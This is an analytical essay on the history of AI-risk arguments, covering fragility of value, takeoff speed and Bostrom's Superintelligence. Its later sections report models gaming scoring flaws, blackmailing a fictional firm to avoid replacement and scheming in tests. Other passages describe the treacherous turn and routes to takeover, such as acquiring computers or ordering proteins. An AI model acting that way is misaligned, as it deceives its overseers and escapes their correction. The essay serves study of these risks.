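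Hanson had read all the posts and still disagreed with the conclusion. He asked in a comment on the 2009 post whether Yudkowsky thought the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values. If only a tiny fraction of possible values are worthwhile, it seems suspicious that blind evolution produced some of them. Yudkowsky answered that people judge evolution's path by the values it gave them, so they naturally find the result fortunate.

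In the same discussion he roughly estimated that an evolved alien species would very probably have something like pleasure and pain, with a medium chance of wanting novelty as people do and a low chance of having a sense of humor. For an AI that grew out of self-improving code, or one whose designers did not understand it, he rated the chance of pleasure and pain as medium and the chances of the other two as low. One commenter thanked him for the estimates but complained that he had given few arguments for them. The estimates still show where he and Hanson could have tested their disagreement. If a taste for novelty is common among minds that arise in very different ways, boredom is a much weaker example of fragile value.

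### Why nearly right might mean nearly worthless

Complexity and fragility are separate claims. Human values are complex if they have no short description. *Complexity of value*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, illustrates this with the philosopher William Frankena's long list of good things and holds that nobody could encode the list in one page of computer code. It grants that this can't be settled without a theory of what makes things valuable. But even a very long list need not be fragile, because losing one item can leave the rest intact, as when a shopper forgets the eggs but buys everything else.

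A commenter on the 2009 post doubted that the details mattered. The chess computer Deep Blue judged positions with a function of 8,000 parts. The commenter argued that an engineer who lost all of them could build a replacement knowing only that the aim was to win at chess, and that human values might likewise be just details of how evolution pursued some simpler aim. Another commenter replied that if Deep Blue had loved those 8,000 parts for their own sake, it would have suffered a terrible loss however well the replacement played. This reply seems right, if incomplete, because people who care about friendship do not care about it as a means of spreading their genes.

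MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) later gave the usual illustration of fragility. Getting 90% of a goal system right does not produce 90% of the value, just as correctly dialing nine of the ten digits of Yudkowsky's phone number does not reach someone 90% similar to him.

The comparison to a phone number explains the claim well but gives no reason to believe it. The digits of a phone number are useful only together, and people disagree about whether values work like that. One critic suggested comparing values to an address book instead, since someone who loses one of ten friends' numbers can still call the other nine.

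Armstrong built a toy model in *On the fragility of values* that makes the assumption explicit. Let a future have a hundred valuable components, such as friendship, love and autonomy, and let its overall value *U* be the lowest of the hundred scores:

U = min(u₁, u₂, ..., u₁₀₀)

If the programmers forget autonomy and give the AI a goal *V*, the lowest of the other 99, the AI has no reason to raise autonomy above zero. *U* is then probably zero too.

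When resources are limited, a strong optimizer whose goal omits autonomy has a reason to remove it rather than leave some in place out of indifference. Suppose there are 100 units of resources, and each unit raises one component by one point. An AI with the right goal gives every component one unit, so *U* is 1. An AI whose goal omits autonomy spreads that component's unit evenly over the other 99, raising each to 100/99, or about 1.01. This reduces *U* to 0, destroying everything of value for a 1% gain on the AI's own measure. The fragility comes entirely from how the components combine, because if *U* were the average of the hundred scores instead of the lowest, the second world would be exactly as good as the first.

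Armstrong concluded that values are fragile while people are writing them down but fairly robust afterwards. Suppose the AI has the complete *U*, plus some unwanted extra goal *W* that can never be worth less than 0 or more than 1. Call the best possible future *x* and the future the AI actually chooses *y*. Since the AI prefers *y*,

U(y) + W(y) ≥ U(x) + W(x), so U(y) ≥ U(x) − 1

The mistake lowers *U* by at most one point, which is trivial if *U* can reach the thousands. Adding a small, bounded whim is therefore harmless, but leaving something out can be fatal, and designers who had done so would not know it.

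Commenters also questioned the part of the argument about omitted values. One pointed out that the modern world produces a great deal of carbon dioxide even though nobody is trying to maximize it, so an AI might likewise produce some autonomy as a by-product. Armstrong's side replied that industry mass-produces only a few of the possible molecules, so most things that nobody aims for do not appear.

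Yudkowsky's examples and Armstrong's model both delete an entire value. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, notes in *An even deeper atheism* (2024) that Katja Grace of AI Impacts has objected that these are rather specific ways for values to be slightly different. Carlsmith also quotes Yudkowsky's broader claim that if you began to mutate an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, the value of what the AI created would fall off rapidly. There is much less evidence for this broader claim. Many of the original arguments concern AIs whose goals are nothing like human values, and a reader can easily agree that a galaxy of paperclips is worthless while doubting that a galaxy of slightly odd happiness would be.

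Carlsmith thinks the nearest thing to a formal argument is "extremal Goodhart". Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people aim at it. In the extremal version, two goals lead to similar choices among familiar options because options that score well on one usually score well on the other. A much more powerful optimizer searches far more options, and the correlation may not hold across them. The option that scores highest on the slightly wrong goal may then be no better, by the right one, than a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith does not consider this argument airtight, and someone would still have to explain when and why the correlation fails.

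### Simple moral theories as machine goals

A programmer who saw no way to list every human value might try to give the AI a moral theory instead. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) explained why they expected this to go badly. They imagined an unstoppable genie who demands a consistent set of moral principles and will then enforce it across the universe forever. The genie is dangerous because it has the power to reach its goals by methods nobody expects, and because it takes instructions literally and ignores common sense.

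If you tell the genie to maximize pleasure, it may fill the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each replaying the same blissful moment. If you tell it to minimize suffering, it can painlessly kill everyone. Telling it to satisfy human desires is also a problem, because people's desires conflict with one another and are often inconsistent even within one person. The genie might find it easier to rewire everyone to want only to lie quietly on the ground than to satisfy the desires they already have. Lists of rules fail too, because rules can conflict and never cover every situation.

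Muehlhauser and Helm called these cases intuition pumps and supported them with research on the psychology and neuroscience of motivation. They still saw promise in aiming for what people would want under ideal conditions, for instance if they knew more. In his 2011 paper, Yudkowsky similarly described Friendly AI as a problem that could be solved, but not simply, and recommended that an AI learn human values in detail.

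Many posts on LessWrong dismissed the possibility that morality is both simple and objective. A commenter on *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* thought this overconfident and cited a survey in which 56.3% of philosophers accepted or leaned toward moral realism, compared with 27.7% for anti-realism. Moral realism is the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. But even if those facts turned out to be simple, a superintelligence could discover them without caring about them, and in that case realism would not remove the danger.

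Muehlhauser and Helm imagined a genie that would return in fifty years, and asked what chance people had of finding a satisfactory moral theory by then, having failed for several thousand years. Their argument is about preparation time, and the fragility of human values cannot settle whether fifty years is enough. If everyone who has tried since Plato has failed, even a hundred years looks hopeless, but fifty might be plenty if hardly anybody has worked on the problem in a form a machine could use.

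### What the argument needs besides fragility

The fragility of human values does not by itself make catastrophe likely. Suppose, for illustration, that designers have a 10% chance of getting a superintelligence's goals right, a 50% chance of a near miss and a 40% chance of being far off. If a near miss is as bad as a complete failure, the risk of catastrophe if superintelligence is built is 90%. If a near miss is acceptable, the risk is 40%. The fragility premise could therefore account for much of someone's pessimism, but how much depends on how well designers can specify the goals.

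The argument also requires *extreme optimization*. People with somewhat different values live together tolerably because nobody rearranges the world to suit their own values perfectly. An AI that settled for a good enough result, or stopped when people objected, might do little harm even if its goals were slightly wrong. The argument relies mainly on extreme optimization when the AI's goals are nearly right. Extreme optimization matters less when the goals are far off, since even an AI that put limited effort into making paperclips would have no reason to produce friendship.

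The argument's other requirement is a *single controlling goal system*. If an AI that lacks boredom controls 1% of the galaxy, the other 99% can still be interesting. A commenter on the 2009 post agreed with Yudkowsky that relentlessly optimizing a badly chosen goal would make the universe dull, but thought this could happen only if one system gained and kept an overwhelming advantage over everything else. Yudkowsky expected one system to do so, largely because he expected a fast takeoff. Muehlhauser and Helm assumed a single AI for simplicity, and noted that the results of several competing AIs could be even harder to predict. Several AIs would not help much if they all lacked the same value.

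None of these premises includes a date. An endless replay of one experience would be as worthless if it began in 2100 as in 2030. MIRI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* declined to forecast "any particular time when such AI will be developed", then argued that the risk should be taken seriously. In *The Value Loading Problem*, Yudkowsky (2015) wrote that his concern about superintelligence did not mean he thought it was "going to happen soon".

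In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky discussed time only when he considered whether anyone would do the work. He thought it more likely that the problem was "solvable but no one will get around to solving it in time" than that it was beyond human ability. He also warned that people could not count on much notice before AI arrived, and that laying the foundations would take years.

### Whether other people's values would be fragile too

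Carlsmith worries mainly that the argument proves too much. If extreme optimization for slightly different values leads to a worthless future, the same should hold for the differences between people's values. Some of his friends would happily accept endless repetition of the best experience, or a life inside an experience machine. By Yudkowsky's standard, a future optimized for their values would contain almost nothing of worth. Even two people who agree that only pleasure matters might differ slightly about which pleasure is best, and a future optimized for one person's values could then be worthless to the other.

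Yudkowsky's side could reply that people would come to agree if they reflected long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has properly defended. He points out that Soares expects the first AIs to have messy motives whose final form depends on the details of how they resolve their internal conflicts, and that this also describes people fairly well.

Carlsmith thinks a great many people would do far better with the universe than a paperclip maximizer would. If he is right, something limits how far fragility applies, and it might also protect against some imperfect AIs. An AI that had learned from human writing and behavior, for instance, might differ from us less than Yudkowsky's examples do. The fragility argument seems most secure for goals unrelated to human ones, and least secure for the near misses that a careful team would be likely to produce.

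### Understanding human values and acting on them

Yudkowsky wrote the chapter when no program could discuss ethics sensibly. By 2022 there was new evidence, which Grace used against the fragility argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. Human faces, like human values, are hard to describe and easy to get wrong, yet machine learning systems were producing convincing faces without leaving out features such as the nose. Perhaps they could learn human values just as well. A defender of the argument can answer that producing a typical face is different from finding the image that scores highest on a program's measure of facehood, which may not look like a face. A superintelligence would be doing something more like searching for the highest score.

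Matthew Barnett, then at the research group Epoch, went further in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He argued that MIRI had seen a major difficulty in obtaining any explicit function that could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as a person can. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, could more or less do this if you described an outcome and asked. Barnett claimed that one part of the alignment problem had therefore turned out easier than MIRI's writings implied, and that its researchers should have become somewhat more optimistic. He did not claim that GPT-4's ability solved alignment, or that MIRI had expected AIs never to understand people.

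Yudkowsky and others associated with MIRI replied that they had always expected a superintelligence to know what people value. They said the hard part was getting those values into its preferences so that it would act on them.

Both sides can quote the older texts, and Barnett's reading of them is a natural one. In the smiley-face example, the trouble starts with a network that may "classify a tiny picture of a smiley-face" as a smiling human, a mistake that GPT-4 would not make. Yudkowsky also called getting a machine to do what its programmers mean "a major, nontrivial technical challenge of Friendly AI". *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* points out that his question about smiley faces was not rhetorical, because he went on to describe the AI making this mistake.

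But in the same chapter, Yudkowsky warned against expecting the AI to notice and correct the error. The code "is not given to the AI" to inspect and hand back, he wrote: "The code *is* the AI." In *Value is Fragile* he added that human values "will not appear from nowhere to rebuke and revoke the utility function" of an AI that maximizes paperclips. These passages support the reply and are as old as the others.

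Yudkowsky seems to have thought that two steps were unsolved, obtaining an accurate description of human values and making an AI pursue it. Barnett was right that language models had brought real progress on the first. How much that progress should lower someone's risk estimate depends on how hard they had thought the first step was. Someone who gave the first step a 50% chance and the second 20% would have put success at 10%, and should raise that to 20% once the first is done. There is no reason to change an estimate that always treated the first step as easy.

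A model may judge ordinary situations well but fail on the strange ones that a superintelligence could create. According to LessWrong's entry *Complexity of value*, truth-finding has a simple core and goodness does not. An AI that learns to find the truth on many problems should therefore carry that skill over to new ones, but an AI trained to behave well on three kinds of problem may behave badly on a fourth.

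Yudkowsky and Soares used a similar idea in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In his review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson summarized it as the claim that you can predict little from a mind's training about what it will want outside the conditions it trained in. For example, evolution shaped people to want food and children, but they invented sucralose and contraception. This version of the argument does not depend on programmers leaving something out of a specification.

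Experiments in 2025 found that models sometimes act against values they can describe. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, caught OpenAI's o3 model cheating on programming and research tasks by exploiting flaws in the scoring. When METR asked o3 whether such behavior fitted what the user intended, it answered no all ten times. Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic placed models from several companies in a fictional firm that planned to replace them, and many of the models resorted to blackmail. Some did so after writing in their reasoning that it was unethical.

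These results support MIRI's distinction between knowing and caring, but they are not examples of value fragility, because neither experiment involved an AI with nearly right values and the power to reshape the world to fit them. The scenario at the fictional firm left the models few other options by design, and o3's cheating spoiled a test score.

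## The argument that there is only one attempt, 2008 to 2014

Fragile values would worry people less if they could try again. Engineers learn a great deal from bridges that fall down, and a team whose first superintelligence had no taste for novelty might hope to switch it off and add what they forgot. MIRI's researchers and Bostrom thought nobody would get that chance, for reasons that build on one another:

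- An AI becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself, and each improvement helps it find the next.
- The improvement is fast, and nearly all of it happens inside a single project.
- That project's AI gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let one agent dominate the world.
- Tests on the AI while it was weak did not reveal what it would do once it was strong.

An AI in that position could stop anyone from correcting its goals, so people would not get a second attempt if the first failed. Hardly anyone in the debate denied that AI would eventually help to improve AI, but people disagreed about how fast this would happen and whether one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world.

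### A brain in a box in a basement

The mathematician I. J. Good described self-improving AI in 1965. He reasoned that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and could therefore set off an "intelligence explosion". Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this idea in blog posts in 2008, and held a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011.

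The best-known image of the disagreement, "a brain in a box in a basement", comes from the live debate, although Garfinkel dates it to 2008. Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase for the scenario he tended to picture, in which a small team builds an AI that can reprogram itself. The AI absorbs whatever it finds useful on the internet and works out how proteins fold. It then emails a DNA sequence to a laboratory that posts back the finished proteins within 72 hours, and uses those to start building molecular machines. (A specialized program, DeepMind's AlphaFold, largely solved the problem of predicting protein structures in 2020, and it could not reprogram itself or do much else.)

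Hanson originally gave the figure of twenty orders of magnitude in about a week as a summary of Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky replied that it sounded right only for the very end of the process, once the AI had nanotechnology. He expected that pushing an AI to the critical point would take some number of years. After that, he expected it to improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology, and by more afterwards.

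Yudkowsky also wrote that the argument did not need a one-week takeoff, and that one lasting two years would "still carry the weight". Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years might be difficult but was "hardly unheard-of". Unlike the one-week version, the two-year version of his argument therefore depends on secrecy, or on outsiders failing to act on what they see.

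### Chimpanzees, genomes and neurons

No self-improving AI existed to study, so Yudkowsky took most of his evidence from biology. Humans and chimpanzees separated about five million years ago, which he thought was too recent for evolution to have built much new machinery. They have nearly the same brain areas, and a human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees together cannot do the work of one human scientist. A modest change in design had apparently produced an enormous change in ability, and Yudkowsky thought an AI might cross a similar threshold.

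In Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008), two observers argue about the prospects of brains before humans have accomplished much. The skeptic notes that natural selection takes millions of years to design anything, and that hominids have so far made only handaxes. The skeptic would have been wrong despite reasoning sensibly from all the available history.

Hanson explained the gap differently. Humans acquired a way of passing on what they learned, probably language, so discoveries could accumulate in a culture without genetic change. On this account, power comes from what a society has accumulated, and a clever newcomer with no access to it is no threat. Yudkowsky answered with the case of Kanzi, an ape who grew up among researchers and learned to communicate surprisingly well, but never became a scientist. He was right that culture is useless to an animal that can't absorb it. But this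 supports only the claim that there was one important threshold. His argument also needs either a second threshold above the human level or a long run of rapid gains.

At Jane Street he also argued from the size of the genome that the design of the brain must be fairly short, and shorter than Microsoft's Windows Vista. Human DNA holds about 750 megabytes of information, at least 90% of it junk by his estimate, and roughly 30,000 genes specify the entire body. He guessed that building an AI would take about ten more insights as large as the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality.

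A system with a short design can still need a vast amount of learning before it is useful, as a newborn baby does. Language models support part of each man's view, since the programs that train them are short but need far more text and computation than Yudkowsky expected.

He was also impressed by the speed of computers. Neurons fire at most a couple of hundred times a second, while a processor of the time ran at two billion cycles a second. If an AI could think like a person but a million times faster, it would do a year of thinking in about 31 seconds, and as much as would fit in all the time since Socrates in less than a day. It might also increase its hardware thousands of times over within minutes, by renting computers or breaking into them, whereas hominid brains took five million years to grow fivefold.

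### Hanson's case for shared progress

In the 1960s, the engineer Douglas Engelbart set out to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 he had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson thought that if any group could have improved itself past everyone else, it was this one. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

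He thought the same was true of minds. In his terms, a mind's *architecture* is its basic design, and its *content* is everything it knows and can do. He compared minds to New York, whose badly placed roads and subways are easy to list. A better-planned city in the desert still would not draw many people away, because New York's strength is the people already there and the many specific things they do. If AIs improve mainly by gaining content, and developers share standards and copy one another, the whole industry may grow very quickly without any single project getting far ahead.

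Hanson doubted that enough architectural insights existed for a system to overtake the world. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply its ability by about a million (2²⁰), which he considered nowhere near enough.

Yudkowsky replied that AI projects of the time shared very little, so improvements would stay with the team that made them. Each team wrote its own code, and two AIs with different designs could not exchange what they had learned, even if both had just seen the same apple. This was a fair description of 2008, but most leading labs later built their language models on the same published design, the transformer. That looks more like the industry Hanson described, in which improvements spread between teams.

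Hanson thought the historical record gave reason to watch for a transition, perhaps several years long, to an economy growing a hundred or a thousand times faster. Three comparable jumps had come with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Humans displaced their rivals almost completely, but early farmers and industrialists shared much more of the gains, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily.

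Yudkowsky also questioned whether sharing among AIs would protect humans. He wrote that it is much easier to argue that AIs won't leave one another behind than that they won't all leave humans behind, and that they might then easily agree to cut people out. Hanson replied that the AIs would depend on property rights and other institutions to keep peace among themselves, and would not want to endanger those institutions by exterminating one group of owners. If Yudkowsky was right, humanity could have only one attempt even without a single dominant AI, because a whole population of AIs with bad goals would be just as hard to correct.

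Hanson told the audience at Jane Street that there was a chance Yudkowsky was right and that somebody ought to be working on the problem, though he thought the chance was small.

### Growth that fizzles and growth that explodes

In April 2013, MIRI's *"Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" Released* (2013) announced a 93-page report on what it called an open problem in the institute's research. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) wanted to state his disagreement with Hanson in a form that evidence could settle. He asked how much further an AI improves when it uses its improved abilities to improve itself again.

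He borrowed the letter *k* from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces in a pile of uranium. For an AI, *k* is loosely how many more points of ability it can gain from each point it has just gained. In the example below, programmers improve an AI by 10 points and it then reinvests every gain. The numbers are invented, and *k* stays constant.

| *k* | Gain in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 20 | Total after 20 rounds |
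|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | almost 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 200 |
| 1.2 | 10 | 12 | 14.4 | 319 | 1,867 |

With *k* at 0.5, the AI never gains more than 20 points in total. Yudkowsky called this an intelligence fizzle, which might happen because easy discoveries run out and each further step takes exponentially more work. He called growth with *k* slightly above 1 an intelligence combustion and attributed roughly this view to Hanson. In that scenario, AIs gradually take over more of the world's mental work, and the economy eventually doubles every month to every year. An intelligence explosion requires a *k* well above 1 and rounds that follow one another quickly.

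The world's first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942, shows how much the length of a round matters. Its *k* was 1.0006. Most neutrons appear at once, but about 0.6% come later, from the decay of fission products, and the chain reaction could not keep growing without them. The reactor's output therefore doubled only every two minutes. Fermi shut it down after 28 minutes, or about fourteen doublings. If *k* had been 1.0006 without the late neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second, and fourteen doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds.

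An AI that must wait for new chip factories is like Fermi's pile, but if it can improve by rewriting its code or renting more servers, each round of improvement might take hours. Yudkowsky added that he was not arguing from the analogy, since uranium is not intelligent. Fermi could pull out his control rod in small steps because he understood neutrons well enough to calculate the effect of each step, and nobody has a comparable theory of AI.

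The value of *k* for an AI is therefore a matter of judgment. Yudkowsky's main evidence that it could be high was again evolution, which did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. In *New report* (2013), his outline of the argument, he attributed most of the difference between *Australopithecus* and modern humans to better software rather than bigger brains. Hanson had already objected in 2008 that a story in which two things speed each other up can always produce runaway growth on paper if it leaves out diminishing returns. In reality, he argued, dozens of factors interact and usually produce steady exponential growth.

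*k* could also change as the AI improves. It might start at 1.2 and fall below 1 once the AI has made the easy improvements, and the AI's growth would then stop. For there to be only one attempt, the AI has to get far enough ahead before that happens.

### How large a lead has to be

Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long they would take in *Superintelligence* (2014). A slow one lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. (Other writers often called anything up to a few months fast.) He thought of the rate of improvement as a fraction:

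rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the amount of skilled effort going into making the system smarter, and *recalcitrance* is how hard the system is to improve. At what Bostrom called the crossover, the system begins to supply most of that effort itself. Its progress then increases optimization power, and the takeoff speeds up unless recalcitrance rises just as fast.

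The speed of the takeoff determines how much a head start is worth. If one project is six months ahead of its nearest rival and the takeoff lasts a week, the leader has a superintelligence long before the rival's takeoff begins. If the takeoff lasts ten years, the rival starts when the leader is only a twentieth of the way through, and the rival probably has time to copy, buy or steal what it lacks.

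In a reading group on the book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a team with a budget of a billion dollars (comments on Katja Grace, 2014, *Superintelligence 7*). A thousandfold rise in productivity would make the team equivalent to a trillion-dollar enterprise, still smaller than the world's militaries. A ten-thousandfold rise would bring it to ten trillion dollars, roughly an eighth of world output at the time. Another commenter objected that a project need not outproduce the world, since it could steal, or control only the parts of the economy that matter in a conflict.

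Christiano thought theft was more likely to happen in the other direction, with governments confiscating the assets of a firm that had become too powerful. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast rise in ability would give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise. Without such a rise, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

Readers in the group also looked for precedents. One proposed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men with better technology defeated millions. Others replied that the Spanish owed much of their success to European diseases and large numbers of local allies. The first reader also suggested the United States in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. Grace found this plausible but pointed out that the country was already a large fraction of the world, and that a small group inside it would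 have had much more trouble taking over.

None of these cases is close to a basement project. But the Spanish example shows that a newcomer can win by exploiting existing conflicts, and an AI could do that too.

### The treacherous turn

Even in a sudden takeoff, people could correct mistakes if they could find out beforehand what the AI would do. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that testing was "not sufficient to guarantee" that an AI had acquired the right values. Bostrom's book explains why more fully, in a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* (2014).

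Bostrom imagined decades in which driverless vehicles and military robots occasionally kill people by mistake. Engineers respond by making the systems smarter, accidents become rarer, and everyone concludes, on good evidence, that smarter AI is safer. Then a team with a promising general AI tests it in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the outside world. The AI cooperates more reliably as it gets smarter, so the team lets it out. Once it is strong enough, it starts to pursue goals that its makers never intended. Bostrom summed up the pattern as "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous", and called the AI's change in behavior the *treacherous turn*.

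In the obvious version, the AI understands its position and behaves well so that people will trust it. But it may not care about its own survival. If it expects its makers to replace it with another AI that has similar goals, it could deliberately malfunction in a way that teaches them a false lesson, so they trust the next system too much.

In another version, the AI does not deceive anyone at first. In Bostrom's example, an AI's goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. For a long time the best way to do this is to give helpful answers and earn money. Later the AI becomes clever enough to realize that it could achieve this by putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. An inspector who had read the AI's mind perfectly a year earlier would have found no plot, because the AI had not yet thought of one.

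The passage does not estimate how likely this is, and it leaves out an intermediate stage. An AI would presumably be able to think of deceiving people before it became good at it, and its clumsy attempts would alert its makers. Apollo Research and OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reported behavior consistent with scheming in controlled tests of several leading models. Researchers caught these models, which suggests there can be warnings, though nobody can count the attempts that went unnoticed.

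### Whether a later arrival would help

None of these steps requires AI to be close. Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* records a discussion in which Yudkowsky spoke to the funder Holden Karnofsky of an AI project "30 years from now that's about to destroy the world". He had never had much hope that he could bring such a project a set of results that would make its AI safe. In the 2013 report, he treated the speed of an intelligence explosion as a question for research, but listed its date among the things that people probably could not work out.

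The date could still affect the argument by changing how much computing power is available. If the price of computation halves every two years, the same money buys about a thousand times as much after a 20-year delay. If AI was delayed by a missing insight, whoever finds that insight can immediately run the new AI on far more hardware than it needs, and the delay makes the takeoff faster. Yudkowsky believed that hardware was already well ahead of AI theory in 2008.

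If hardware was the limiting factor, there is no such surplus. The first human-level AI can barely run on the best machines of its day, and everyone can see it coming as the machines improve. A late arrival therefore makes a sudden takeoff more likely only if hardware keeps improving while AI theory lags behind. Shulman, whose median estimate was around 2080, expected hardware progress to slow sharply, so the surplus might not have grown much by then.

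More years would also help an industry like the one Hanson described to develop, with common standards, insurers who demand tests, and many firms at a similar level. That would make it harder for one project to get far ahead of the others. So it was unclear whether a delay would make the takeoff more or less sudden, and someone who moved their arrival date from 2040 to 2080 had no obvious reason to become more hopeful about a second chance.

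The treacherous turn weakens the case for hope a little further. Trial and error ordinarily improves with time because engineers see more failures. If the failure that matters can't appear in a weak system, forty years of testing weak systems may teach people less about it than expected, though forty years of theory might teach them more.

### Gradual progress and the first critical try

Garfinkel suggested in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that fast takeoff was arguably the central premise of the classic case. Presentations of the case often began by arguing for a fast takeoff, derived a decisive strategic advantage from it, and based the rest of the argument on that. If he is right about the structure, the researchers who have since come to doubt a fast takeoff should also have become less sure that there would be only one attempt.

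Christiano made the best-known case for a slower takeoff in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*, while he was a researcher at OpenAI. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, so even in a slow takeoff the world economy would grow faster than it ever has.

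His main reason was that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at some valuable task, someone will usually have built one that is slightly worse at it. With many people competing, that earlier system will already have changed the world. He also answered the argument from chimpanzees. Evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for the ability to build a technological civilization, so they were very bad at it, and that ability could improve suddenly once selection began to favor the relevant skills. But AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage, so they are less likely to miss such a large improvement.

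Yudkowsky and Soares answered this line of thought in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that however small the steps, there must be a first time an AI is able to kill everyone if it chooses to. All the evidence its makers have about it comes from systems that lacked that option. The makers' methods have to work on this first try, because a failure would leave no one alive to learn from it. The claim is close to Yudkowsky's 2008 remark that a two-year takeoff would be enough, but without a time limit.

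Clara Collier, reviewing the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, thought its argument still relied on a sudden jump that the book did little to defend. If progress is gradual, the first AI that could take over will closely resemble the last one that could not. Engineers will have studied its predecessors for years, perhaps watched some of them attempt smaller crimes, and may be able to use them to guard the new system. Critics have also pointed out that an AI can't be sure when it has become strong enough. It may try too early and fail, or act on an opportunity that researchers have faked to see what it does.

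Yudkowsky and Soares are right that gradual progress still leaves a first critical try, but it changes how hard that try is. Extrapolating from a system 1% weaker is ordinarily much safer than extrapolating from one a thousand times weaker. They reply that having a real chance to take over changes an AI's behavior in a way that small differences in ability do not. That may be true of an AI that has been waiting for its chance, but it is less plausible for one whose goals are only slightly off and that has never planned a takeover. Whether gradual progress makes people safe therefore depends largely on how common treacherous turns would be.

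### AI research by AI in late 2026

In 2008 nobody could observe AI speeding up AI research. By November 2026, OpenAI could measure how much work its own coding agents were doing, as *Research acceleration* (2026) shows. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives the main results. Without help, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

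Longer tasks were harder. OpenAI reported in September that people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). At the same time, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that faster progress was creating new dangers and called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

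These figures don't measure *k*. Suppose, generously, that agents finish 46% of all research tasks instantly while people do the remaining 54% at their old pace, one after another. Research as a whole would then go at most 1.85 times as fast (1 / 0.54). To estimate *k*, one would also need to know how much that faster research improves the next generation of agents, and how often researchers wait for computing power instead of ideas. But the success rate doubled in seven months, so AI is clearly making a fast-growing contribution to AI research.

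So far, self-improvement looks more like Yudkowsky's "combustion" than his "explosion", and OpenAI describes people as still central to AI development. The heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers were also using $23,000 worth of computing a day to run their agents, so the work is nothing like a basement project.

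## Bostrom's Superintelligence and catastrophe as the default outcome, 2014

### Dates in the book

Bostrom published the best-known version of these arguments, *Superintelligence*, in 2014. He wrote in the preface that it was no part of his argument that "we are on the threshold of a big breakthrough", or that anyone could predict precisely when one would come. He thought a breakthrough was "somewhat likely" this century.

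In the first chapter, Bostrom cited expert surveys that put the median arrival date for human-level AI at 2040 and the chance of arrival by 2075 at 90%, provided nothing seriously disrupted science. He thought the experts gave late dates too little probability. Even without a disruption, he thought the chance that human-level AI would still not exist in 2075, or even in 2100, was higher than 10%. He gave no median of his own there, and his objection mainly concerns the latest dates, so he could have accepted a median near 2040 or preferred a much later one.

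Compared with the experts, Bostrom gave more weight both to a long wait for human-level AI and to a quick transition from there to superintelligence.

Bostrom had a low opinion of forecasts in this field. In the same chapter, he remarked that people in the 1940s had often expected human-level AI in about twenty years, and that the expected date had receded by a year every year since. He called two decades a "sweet spot" for people who predict radical change, because a date that close gets attention but leaves time for breakthroughs nobody can yet describe, and the forecaster may have retired before it arrives. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a set of discussion notes on the book, cites some supporting evidence from Armstrong and Sotala, who found that people were especially willing to predict AI about 20 years ahead.

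Bostrom wrote that the speed of a takeoff mattered because it could change the outcome, "not because it matters exactly when" something happens. On the book's last page he allowed that the intelligence explosion might be "many decades off". Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, complained that many newspaper rebuttals missed this. These rebuttals listed things AI could not yet do, which does not answer someone who thinks the safety problem is hard enough to need decades of work.

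### The argument in chapter 8

With its steps numbered, the argument runs as follows:

1. The first superintelligence may gain a decisive strategic advantage. Its goals would then settle humanity's future.
2. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (the *orthogonality thesis*). Unless its makers take special care, the first superintelligence could therefore easily have a goal unrelated to human welfare.
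3. Almost any final goal gives a superintelligence reasons to protect itself and gather resources (the *instrumental convergence thesis*).
4. People consist of useful atoms, need other resources to live, and might try to interfere.
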